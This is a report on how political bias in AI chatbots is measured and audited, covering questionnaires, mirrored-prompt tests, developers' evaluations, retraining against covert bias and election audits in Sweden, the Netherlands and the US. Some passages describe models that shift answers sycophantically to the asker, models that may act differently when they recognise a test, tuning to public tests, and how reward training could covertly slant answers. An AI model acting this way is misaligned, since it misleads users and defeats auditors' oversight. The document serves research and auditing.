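Comparing mirrored requests probably needs the least political judgement. An official only has to check whether the model helps supporters and opponents of gun control equally well, not whether gun control works. This is also close to the test of consistency that best separates steering from honest reporting. Officials would still have to choose the pairs. Phan and colleagues match Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, and somebody could dispute either match. If the records show that crime fell, a request to argue that it rose is not a fair counterpart to a request to argue that it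 fell.

A political neutrality rule would have to test models for both balance and helpfulness. Phan and colleagues point out that a model that hedges every answer will look balanced while helping nobody, and that one that eagerly adopts any user's slant will look equally helpful to all while writing propaganda for each of them. Testing only for balance would push developers towards the first kind of model, and testing only for helpfulness would push them towards the second.

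### A centre that moves

The political centre differs between countries, so the same answer can be moderate in one and extreme in another. American polls show majority support for the death penalty, while every member of the European Union has abolished it. Earlier studies that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi review found that ChatGPT's views aligned with those of the Democratic Party in the United States, Labour in the United Kingdom and the Greens in Germany. Models can also make different moral judgements in different languages, and their political leanings vary with the developer's region. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports that, when describing prominent political figures, Western models tended to favour those associated with human rights and inclusivity, while Chinese models tended to favour those associated with state stability and economic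 control.

The centre also moves over time. The Overton window is the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable to express at a given time, and a model trained on several decades of text may reflect an older window than the current one. A standard based on public opinion would require new polls in every country and adjusting the model after each one. If support for the driving charge fell from 60% to 45%, an answer that complied last year would now break the rule, although neither the model nor the evidence had changed.

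Tests that use mirrored requests are less affected by these shifts, though not immune to them. In the 1990s most Republican politicians in the United States favoured free trade, but by the 2020s a Republican president was imposing tariffs. A test that asks for the case for tariffs and the case for free trade would still detect unequal treatment, but a tester who used the old party labels would misidentify which party the model favoured.

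## How political slant in a model is measured

Enforcing any standard of neutrality requires measuring how far a model departs from it. Researchers ask the model political questions, score its answers and compare the scores with a reference point. Some use questionnaires written for people, and others compare the model's answers with opinion polls. Paired-prompt tests send the model mirrored requests from opposing political sides. Researchers also let the model write freely and have people or another model score the text. The same model can look slanted on one of these tests and balanced on another.

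### Questionnaires and opinion polls

The best-known questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". It normally places people on an economic axis and a social axis. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) reduced it to a single scale in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Strong agreement with a right-wing statement counts as 2, agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2. The signs are reversed for left-wing statements. The model's score is the average, and a negative score means the model leans left.

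Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of the 62 statements as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as neither. A model that mildly agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20) ÷ 62 = 0.26, a little to the right. Models, like people, tend to agree with statements, so the imbalance cannot explain why most models score on the left.

The Pew Political Typology, a quiz from the Pew Research Center, works in much the same way with multiple-choice questions. On both questionnaires, the authors chose where to put the centre. Opinion polls offer a firmer reference point because they record how Democrats and Republicans answered.

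To compare a model with a poll, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to move to match each party's. Suppose a question has four answers, from "much more regulation" to "much less", and the model always picks the first. Among Democrats, 60% pick the first answer, 30% the second and 10% the third. Matching them means moving 30% of the model's answers by one step and 10% by two, an average of 0.5 steps. Among Republicans, the four answers get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so the average move is 2.0 steps. Dividing by the longest possible move, three steps, gives distances of 0.17 and 0.67, so the model is closer to the Democrats on this question.

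Törnberg and Schimmel applied all three instruments to six models from five developers in April 2026, and every model leaned left on each. Political Compass scores ranged from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pew quiz scores, where −1 is the left end of the scale, ranged from −0.18 to −0.70. The models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of 1,540 poll questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. The polls date from 2017 to 2021, so they reflect the parties' views at that time.

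### How the asker changes the answer

The researchers then asked the models again, varying the political identity the user claimed. They used both questionnaires and the 500 poll questions with the widest gaps between the parties. One version opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat." The questions and answer options stayed the same. The whole study collected 30,990 responses.

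With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of these poll questions. When the introduction described a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50. Describing a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect, raising the share to between 85% and 93%.

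The models moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat when measured by distance from each party's answers. The gap is smaller when measured by the shares themselves, which fell by 28 to 62 percentage points for the Republican and rose by 10 to 17 for the Democrat. Models that already answer like Democrats also have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the shift largely to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. They argue that models already take the standard test's questions to come from someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to describe who was asking a question that had no introduction, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models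 which option the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when there was no introduction, 87% when the asker was introduced as a progressive and 19% when the asker was introduced as a conservative.

Some of their other results fit this account less well. The models placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost at the midpoint. The models may simply have treated the answer they were about to give as the one the asker wanted. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers right by less than a tenth as much as introducing the asker as a conservative Republican, so most of the lean remains when the asker is not a researcher. The models could also have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that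 this probably explains part of the shift but doubt that it explains all of it.

The study weakens the claim that a left-leaning score proves a developer deliberately gave its model left-wing views. A developer that wanted to convert conservatives would be unlikely to build a model that agrees with them as soon as they identify themselves. Models from all five developers also showed this pattern, which suggests a shared cause in their training, such as rewarding answers that raters like.

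This doesn't clear the developers, though, because the slant still appears when users don't mention their politics, and those users probably include many undecided voters. A company that wanted to influence elections might be satisfied with a model that agrees with committed partisans and slants its answers to everyone else.

### Scoring what a model writes

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose one of four answers, and a model forced to choose may express a view it wouldn't otherwise express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi therefore turned each Political Compass statement into an essay topic. They used another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate how strongly each essay agreed with the statement. The researchers also rated 248 essays themselves, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's assessments matched theirs in 90.3% of cases.

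This method separates a model's default position from the range of positions it will argue for on request. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the widest range, still had a default of −5.1 on both axes, which run from −10 to 10. GPT-4o had nearly as wide a range, but its default was −0.4 on the economic axis, close to the centre. The default matters more for steering because it is what a user gets by asking an open question. Newer models generally had wider ranges than older ones but defaults further to the left.

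*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 4,600 real social media posts by politicians from the ruling and opposition camps of 23 countries. Each model answered five multiple-choice questions about a post, wrote a reply to it and wrote a comment for a quote post. Another model judged whether the reply and the comment supported or opposed the original post. The researchers discarded posts on which a model contradicted itself. Most models supported posts by Ukrainian politicians and opposed those from Russia's ruling party.

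People checked 35 cases and found that the judging model had classified 31 of the replies and 28 of the comments correctly. That is accurate enough to compare two parties across hundreds of posts, but not to judge any single answer.

### Paired-prompt tests

A paired-prompt test needs no political centre. The tester writes two requests that differ only in the side they take, such as an essay for gun control and an essay against it, and sends each in a separate conversation. A grader then decides whether the left's request got the better answer, the right's did, or the two were about equal. A simple asymmetry score is:

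asymmetry = (L − R) ÷ N

L is the number of pairs in which the left did better, R the number in which the right did better, and N the total. The score runs from −1 (the right always does better) to 1 (the left always does), and 0 means balance. The 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √[((L + R) ÷ N − asymmetry²) ÷ N]

Refusals can change the result a good deal. Take an invented test with 100 pairs:

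| What the model did | Pairs | Side that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Answered both equally well | 70 | Neither |
| Answered both, the left's better | 8 | Left |
| Answered both, the right's better | 7 | Right |
| Refused only the right's request | 10 | Left |
| Refused only the left's request | 2 | Right |
| Refused both | 3 | Neither |

If a tester drops every pair with a refusal, 85 pairs remain and the asymmetry is (8 − 7) ÷ 85 = 0.01, which looks like near-perfect balance. Counting a one-sided refusal as a loss for the refused side gives L = 18 and R = 9, so the asymmetry is 0.09 in the left's favour. The second method is better because a user who gets no essay is worse off than one who gets a weak essay.

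The margin of error on that 0.09 is 0.10, so the tilt could be due to chance. With 1,350 pairs in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to 0.03 and the tilt would be clear. This assumes that the pairs are independent, but requests about the same topic are not, so the true margin would be somewhat wider. The refusals alone differ by 0.08 with a margin of 0.07, which narrowly counts as a real difference. But a tester who checks many components will sometimes find one that exceeds its margin by chance, and should decide which ones to report before testing.

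Many published results give only the share of pairs treated equally, here 73%, which doesn't show which side the model favoured. The share would be the same if all 27 unequal pairs had favoured the right, or if they had been split between the two sides. A model that refused every request could score 100%.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, which cover 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns a probability above 50% to both answers being similarly helpful. The grader rates refusals and the acknowledgement of opposing views separately.

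Phan and colleagues ran the same test on newer models in 2026, and the table combines both sets of results.

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly | Refusals | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near zero | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated | Anthropic |
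| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | Phan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | Phan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | Phan and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | Phan and colleagues |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | Phan and colleagues |

Grok's fall from 96% to 53% may be real, but the two teams may also have set up the models differently. Anthropic ran Grok 4, Llama 4 and its own models with their system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It reports that a system prompt can noticeably change the score.

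Anthropic has kept using the test. Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, scored 94.5%, slightly below the 97.4% of Claude Opus 4.6. The score alone does not show the larger change between the two models, a rise in refusals from 4.0% to 13.5%. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing views substantially more often than Opus 4.7 did.

A Claude model graded the Claude models, so Anthropic checked its verdicts against those of other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Raw agreement is a weak test here because most pairs were even-handed, and two graders who passed every pair would always agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

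The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. The graders had the same instructions but applied different standards of equal treatment.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test that examines one answer at a time. The test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138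 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

Emotional liberal questions moved the models further from objectivity than emotional conservative ones. This seems to contradict Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that conservative askers had the larger effect. Both results can be true if the models start on the left, because conservative prompts would then move them towards the middle before moving them past it, while liberal prompts would move them further left.

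OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If 1% of answers concern politics, up to 1% of those could show such signs, which is still low. But the estimate leaves out web search, and a grader who sees one answer at a time cannot notice that the model adds caveats to only one side's arguments.

### Covert bias and training against it

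Phan and colleagues call this kind of slant covert political bias. They list 38 techniques, including quoting experts from only one side, demanding stronger proof of one side's claims, and ending a sentence on the criticism instead of the praise. Any single use is easy to defend, and the bias appears only when a model treats one side this way more often than the other.

Their test takes 50 pairs of subjects and asks how good, bad, right or wrong each one is, in five phrasings, which makes 1,000 mirrored requests. GPT-5.5 reads the two mirrored answers together and scores how differently they treat their subjects. The average, which the researchers call sentiment consistency, would be 100% for a model with no detectable asymmetry. GPT-5.5 also rates how helpful each answer is by itself, and the researchers call that average helpfulness consistency. The second name is misleading, because a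 model that fully helped the left and always refused the right would get 50%, the same as a model that half-helped everybody.

Commercial models did much worse here than on Anthropic's test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each treated 90% of Anthropic's pairs even-handedly, but their sentiment consistency was 38.0% and 39.3%. Grok 4.1 Fast did best of the seven commercial models in the main comparison, at 47.4%.

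Part of the gap comes from the choice of pairs. For example, the list matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, so the test includes a request to argue that systemic racism is good. A model that responds hesitantly to that request but readily praises rugged individualism is not obviously biased. The list also matches empathy with logic and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel, which reflect stereotypes about voters more than political positions.

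To reduce covert bias, Phan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two answers that looked neutral but had a hidden spin, one left-wing and one right-wing. Qwen then wrote its own answer, and a judge placed it on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing answer) to 5 (like the right-wing one). The reward was highest at 3 and was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so that balanced but evasive answers earned little. For the other half, they rewarded Qwen for directly helping with requests from either side.

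Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and average helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than for any commercial model in the comparison. The training judge used the same list of techniques as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning the judge's criteria. But the model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, which uses different prompts, suggesting that this doesn't explain all of the improvement. Considerable asymmetry remained, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on the largest models.

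Instructions alone achieved less. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's published system prompt raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8%, mainly by making it more guarded with everyone, but its average helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

A developer could also use this method to steer public opinion. Moving the highest reward from 3 to 2 would presumably train a model to lean slightly left in a way that can't be detected from any single answer, and moving it to 4 would do the same for the right. Secretly slanted answers are easy to get. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 all wrote them on request, and at least 94% of their pairs were clearly distinguishable, compared with only 12% of GPT-5.5's pairs.

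### Wording, language, graders and recognition

A small change in a prompt's wording can affect results more than the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast had a sentiment consistency of 18% when Phan and colleagues asked it to "tell me how good" something was, and 71% when they asked it to argue the point. Among the seven commercial models in the main comparison, it ranked fourth with the first wording and first with the second.

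*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models kept the same stance on 24 issues, most of them outside American politics, when the prompt changed. Each question was asked directly, with its wording reversed, with an opposing argument, with arguments for both sides, and in the languages of the countries concerned. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed sides on 5 issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

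Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the country whose language was used in the question. Alali and colleagues suspect this comes from the pretraining text, since Greek and Turkish speakers write differently about the Aegean islands. A test in English is therefore weak evidence of what a developer's users read in Athens or Istanbul.

Many of these questions also ended with the names of two countries in brackets, which forced a model to pick one even if it would normally explain both claims. The online discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* includes the argument that forced answers reveal a model's hidden tendencies, whereas users experience how well the model compensates for them. This is a fair criticism of using questionnaires to measure influence, though hidden tendencies could still matter when a user asks for a one-word answer.

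Results also depend on the grader. When GPT-5.5 judged six commercial models for Phan and colleagues, its own answers came first on the average of the two measures, by 0.2 percentage points. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same answers, GPT-5.5 came fourth. The retrained Qwen model stayed ahead under all four judges, so only large differences hold when the grader changes. Slant is harder to detect if every grader shares a lean with the models it grades, because they will all score a one-sided caveat as accurate. Human graders from both parties could catch this, though they are slower and agree with each other less.

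Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study usually guessed from the format alone that a researcher was asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how someone will grade them. Even if nobody intends it, a model could learn to be more balanced on anything that resembles a political test than it is elsewhere. A developer could also train this behaviour deliberately, using Anthropic's public questions. Testers can make recognition harder by keeping some questions secret and copying the way real users write.

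### What a slant score says about intent

A good score on a broad test is weak evidence that a developer is not steering. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, an average of nine pairs per topic. If a developer slanted every answer on just one topic, a model that would have scored 95% would still score about 94.3%, and Anthropic treats differences of two or three points as negligible. To detect narrow steering, a tester has to guess the subject and write many pairs about it. The subjects on which AI companies have most at stake, such as their own liability, may not have clear left and right positions to compare.

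A score that shows political slant doesn't prove the developer steered the model, but comparing models can help narrow down the cause. If every company's model leans the same way, shared training text or shared rating habits are a more likely explanation than coordinated steering. If only one company's model leans that way, on a subject that affects the company's profits, and the slant appeared between two versions, it is reasonable to suspect steering.

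A slant found in only one developer's models may still be unintended. Models' favouritism towards their own developers, which Finke and Casper measured, may also be unintended. Alali and colleagues found that DeepSeek, whose developer is Chinese, gave answers supporting the Chinese government on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, while the other eight models gave the opposite view. DeepSeek's staff may have chosen to train it this way, Chinese law may have required them to, or the model may have learned these positions from Chinese text. Only instructions, training records or a witness could show which explanation is correct.

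## Audits by outsiders

A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions, the grader and which results to publish. If it is steering opinion on a subject, it has a strong reason to leave that subject out. An outside auditor can test the model on that subject, use the chatbot as customers do, and publish before an election whether or not the timing suits the developer. But outsiders usually have access to much less information than the developer does.

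### What an auditor needs

An auditor first needs access to the product that the public uses. A chatbot app combines the trained model with a system prompt, web search, filters and often a memory of earlier conversations. Researchers tend to use the API instead, because software can send thousands of questions through it cheaply. An API test mostly measures the trained model, so it could miss a political instruction that exists only in the app's system prompt.

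Auditors also need to repeat their tests, because models answer partly at random and developers change their products without notice. An auditor who asks the same questions every month can estimate when the answers changed and look for what the developer altered around that time.

Testing an app on this scale usually means running automated accounts. These look much like spam, and companies' terms of use commonly forbid them. A company could end an audit by closing the accounts, perhaps without knowing what they were for. It could remove that risk by promising in writing not to suspend or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data, but only from the largest services.

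Finally, the company under audit should not fund the audit, since an auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Other funders bring their own pressures, as the audits of three recent elections show.

### The Swedish election

A team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg tested six models before Sweden's parliamentary election of 13 September 2026 (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). They combined 107 policy issues, 97 from three popular online voting guides and ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a tweet. The tasks came from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), a collection drawn from real users' requests. Each combination had three versions: a neutral request, a request for a text in favour and a request for a text against. That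 made 24,717 prompts per model (107 × 77 × 3) and 148,302 in total.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each text supported or opposed the proposal. The researchers turned its judgments into scores from 2 (entirely in favour) to −2 (entirely against) and averaged them across the tasks. Given neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another. Grok differed most, especially on migration, crime and gender.

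| Proposal, neutrally worded prompt | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and school staff to report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreign citizens immediately, even for minor offences | 1.43 | 0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |

Part of this gap may come from Grok's tendency to support whatever the prompt proposed. On 50 of the 107 issues, most of its texts were entirely in favour, compared with 2 issues for OpenAI's model, and the first three proposals in the table are conservative. That tendency can't explain the last row, where Grok leaned against a liberal proposal that the other models supported.

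The researchers also measured how far each model's scores were from the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The ranking may also be partly an artefact, because the voting guides record a party's position as 1 or 2 points for or against, never as zero. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every issue would come closest to whichever party had the mildest positions.

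Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the answers benefited no single party. This fairly summarizes the averages, but a model that is balanced on average over 97 issues can still be slanted on one of them. The team used an API, sent each prompt once, and collected all the answers between 30 July and 12 August. The team also planned for two people to check 540 of Gemini's verdicts but had not finished. The paper is dated two days after the vote, too late for most voters to use.

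### Dutch voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its audit, *AP warns* (2025), eight days before the general election of 29 October 2025. The audit compares four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online voting guides. According to Particle News' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots*, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and the authority tested them with simulated voters whose views matched the positions of Dutch parties. The audit therefore had a correct answer for each voter, which most tests of slant lack.

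In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the green left and Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that other parties, including the Christian democratic CDA, hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

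A test that scored these answers only on a left-right scale might have found them nearly balanced, because the errors towards the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA would largely have cancelled out. A CDA supporter would still have received the wrong advice. The authority blamed the way chatbots work and did not allege intentional manipulation. Its explanation is plausible, since a developer has no obvious reason to favour two opposing parties, and models may name the parties that appear most often in their training data.

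The Dutch chatbots strongly favoured two parties, while the Swedish study found no clear favourite. But the Dutch authority asked chatbots to name a party, and the Swedish researchers asked for texts about policies. A chatbot could write balanced essays on every policy and still send most voters to the same two parties, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

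The authority advised voters against asking chatbots how to vote. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) quotes its deputy head, Monique Verdier, who called the chatbots' operation "unclear and difficult to verify". Her comment suggests the authority, too, was judging them from the outside.

### Partisan sites in American answers

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited the sources that chatbots cite. Its analysts published the results in *POLITICO* on 25 September 2026, before the midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve sites that look like local news outlets but have political backers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one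 answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). With so few answers per chatbot, the margin of error for each percentage is about 20 percentage points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the five chatbots between them is unreliable. The headline figure also doesn't represent election questions in general, because NewsGuard had already selected the sites its prompts involved.

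NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because an alarming audit could help it sell two products. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Pew Research Center reports that the company is also launching a news chatbot that uses only sources NewsGuard has rated as reliable.

In a test by the American broadcaster NPR, ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the House of Representatives, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. ChatGPT cited the sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo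 Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a developer can do something about the problem.

Neither test is evidence that OpenAI was steering its users, because outsiders wrote the partisan material and ChatGPT's search found it. It is also unclear whether a voter would have done better with an ordinary search engine. NPR and NewsGuard compared the two on foreign propaganda, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search results did.

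### Looking for deliberate steering

An auditor who suspects steering can look for sudden changes between versions. Suppose the auditor asks five chatbots the same 400 questions about AI regulation every month. In June, about half of each chatbot's answers favour lighter rules. In July, one chatbot's share rises to 62%, while the others move by no more than two points. With 400 answers a month, chance seldom produces a change of more than about 7 points, so this rise of about 12 points is probably real. With 24 answers, chance could produce a change of 28 points. News events are an unlikely explanation because they would probably have affected the other chatbots too.

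The auditor can then tell roughly where the change came from. If the model has changed in the app but not through the API, the cause is probably the app's system prompt, search or filters. If it has changed in both, the cause is more likely to be training.

The auditor can ask further questions to test whether the change serves the company. If the model now favours lighter rules for banks and drug makers as well, a general change in its training could explain this. If it favours lighter rules only for AI companies, an innocent explanation is much harder to find. The auditor could run the same check with questions about the owner's other businesses or political allies.

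These comparisons don't show whether a political shift was deliberate, because a new model differs from the old one in thousands of ways, any of which might have caused the shift by accident. A developer could also move the answers by one point a month, which is too little for a monthly comparison to detect. Auditors should therefore keep their old results and also compare each new version with the one from a year earlier.

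The Swedish results for Grok show how much outsiders can establish. The researchers used an API, which normally leaves out the chatbot app's system prompt, so the difference in Grok's answers probably came from training. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links the answers to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own political views. xAI had also edited Grok's prompt in 2025 in ways that moved its answers to the right. Together, this evidence makes it reasonable to suspect steering. But the team tested Grok only once, so it could not show when the difference arose, and Musk's public remarks don't reveal what xAI told its raters.

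To settle the question, an auditor would need internal documents, ideally the rating instructions from before and after a change and a record of who asked for the change and why. An outsider can get these only if the company cooperates, an employee leaks them, or the law requires the company to hand them over.

Safety researchers have tested how much inside access matters by planting hidden objectives in models and asking auditors to find them. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while a fourth team that could only converse with the model did not. Later exercises with AI agents as auditors gave more mixed results, and some methods that relied on questioning alone did well. The organisers planted something to find in every exercise, but an auditor of a commercial chatbot doesn't know whether there is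 anything to find. Political steering on one narrow subject could be just as hard to detect through conversation.

### Tuning to the test

A developer can tune its model to an auditor's public questions without intending to cheat. Engineers who use a public test to measure their progress tend to keep changes that raise the score, even if the model's other answers don't improve.

An auditor can keep half of the question pairs secret to detect whether a developer has tuned its model to the public ones. If the model treats 97% of the public pairs even-handedly but only 84% of equally difficult secret ones, the developer has probably done so. The auditor has to replace the secret pairs after each round because the developer receives them on its own servers during the test.

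New questions create another problem, because a change in the score may come from the questions rather than the model. NewsGuard's audits of false claims, for example, use claims spreading in the month of the test. This makes it hard for developers to tune a model to the test, but also hard to compare one month with another. A good audit needs some fixed questions to measure change and some new ones to detect tuning.

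The Swedish study partly avoided the problem. Its writing tasks were already public in English, but the researchers translated them into Swedish and combined them with Swedish political issues. A developer that had tuned its model to American politics would have gained little from that tuning.

### Different users and auditors with politics

Even an honest developer's chatbot may give an auditor different answers from those it gives a voter. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the factors that affect results. The Swedish team left out users' histories and plans to study them next. Auditors could recruit volunteers of different ages and political views to ask fixed questions from their own accounts. That would be slower than using an API, and the volunteers would have to agree to share the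 answers.

An auditor's identity can also affect the result. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a university researcher who audits AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views changed by no more than 5 percentage points. Introducing the asker as a researcher at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, or the Heritage Foundation, a conservative one, had effects similar to, but smaller than, those of naming a party. Two think tanks could therefore ask a model the same questions and report different slants only because each gave its name.

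Auditors' political views can also influence which questions they ask and what they count as a fault. Forum AI, another private auditor, had experts judge 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Its *Introducing NewsBench* puts the chance of a materially flawed answer about the midterms at 90%. That figure combines factual errors, clear partisan leans and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets, so it doesn't measure how many answers were politically slanted. It also doesn't contradict OpenAI's far lower estimate for ChatGPT, which counted only political bias and covered conversations on every subject.

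The best remedy is to have several auditors with different methods, political leanings and funding. A finding deserves more confidence when a conservative group and a progressive one both reach it. NPR's result strengthens NewsGuard's for this reason, but less than a result from an unconnected group would, because the two had worked together on the propaganda test two months earlier.

Each auditor also has to publish enough for critics to check its work: the questions once they are no longer secret, the dates, the model versions, the type of account, the complete answers, the grader's instructions and who paid for the audit. A critic who distrusts the grader can then rescore the same answers. Bruinsma and colleagues print their issues and writing tasks in full. NewsGuard has supplied prompts to researchers on request, which is less useful because the company can decide who receives them.

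### Government pressure on auditors

Governments can pressure auditors whose findings they dislike. NewsGuard is in a dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), mainly over its ratings of news outlets rather than its chatbot audits. In late 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the agency demanded records of the company's methods, communications, employees and ratings going back to 2018 on 20 May 2025. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism.

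The FTC denies this. It says it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard misrepresented Ferguson's remarks (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

On 16 April 2026 the FTC dropped its demand for records, saying that a settlement with the advertising companies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis had made the records unnecessary. The settlement bars those companies from directing advertising based on judgements about news outlets' accuracy or journalistic standards, unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC had already imposed similar terms on a fourth company, Omnicom, as a condition of a merger. NewsGuard says these terms still keep it from selling its ratings to advertising agencies.

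Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in June it argued that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). The appeals court heard the case on 6 October, and the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

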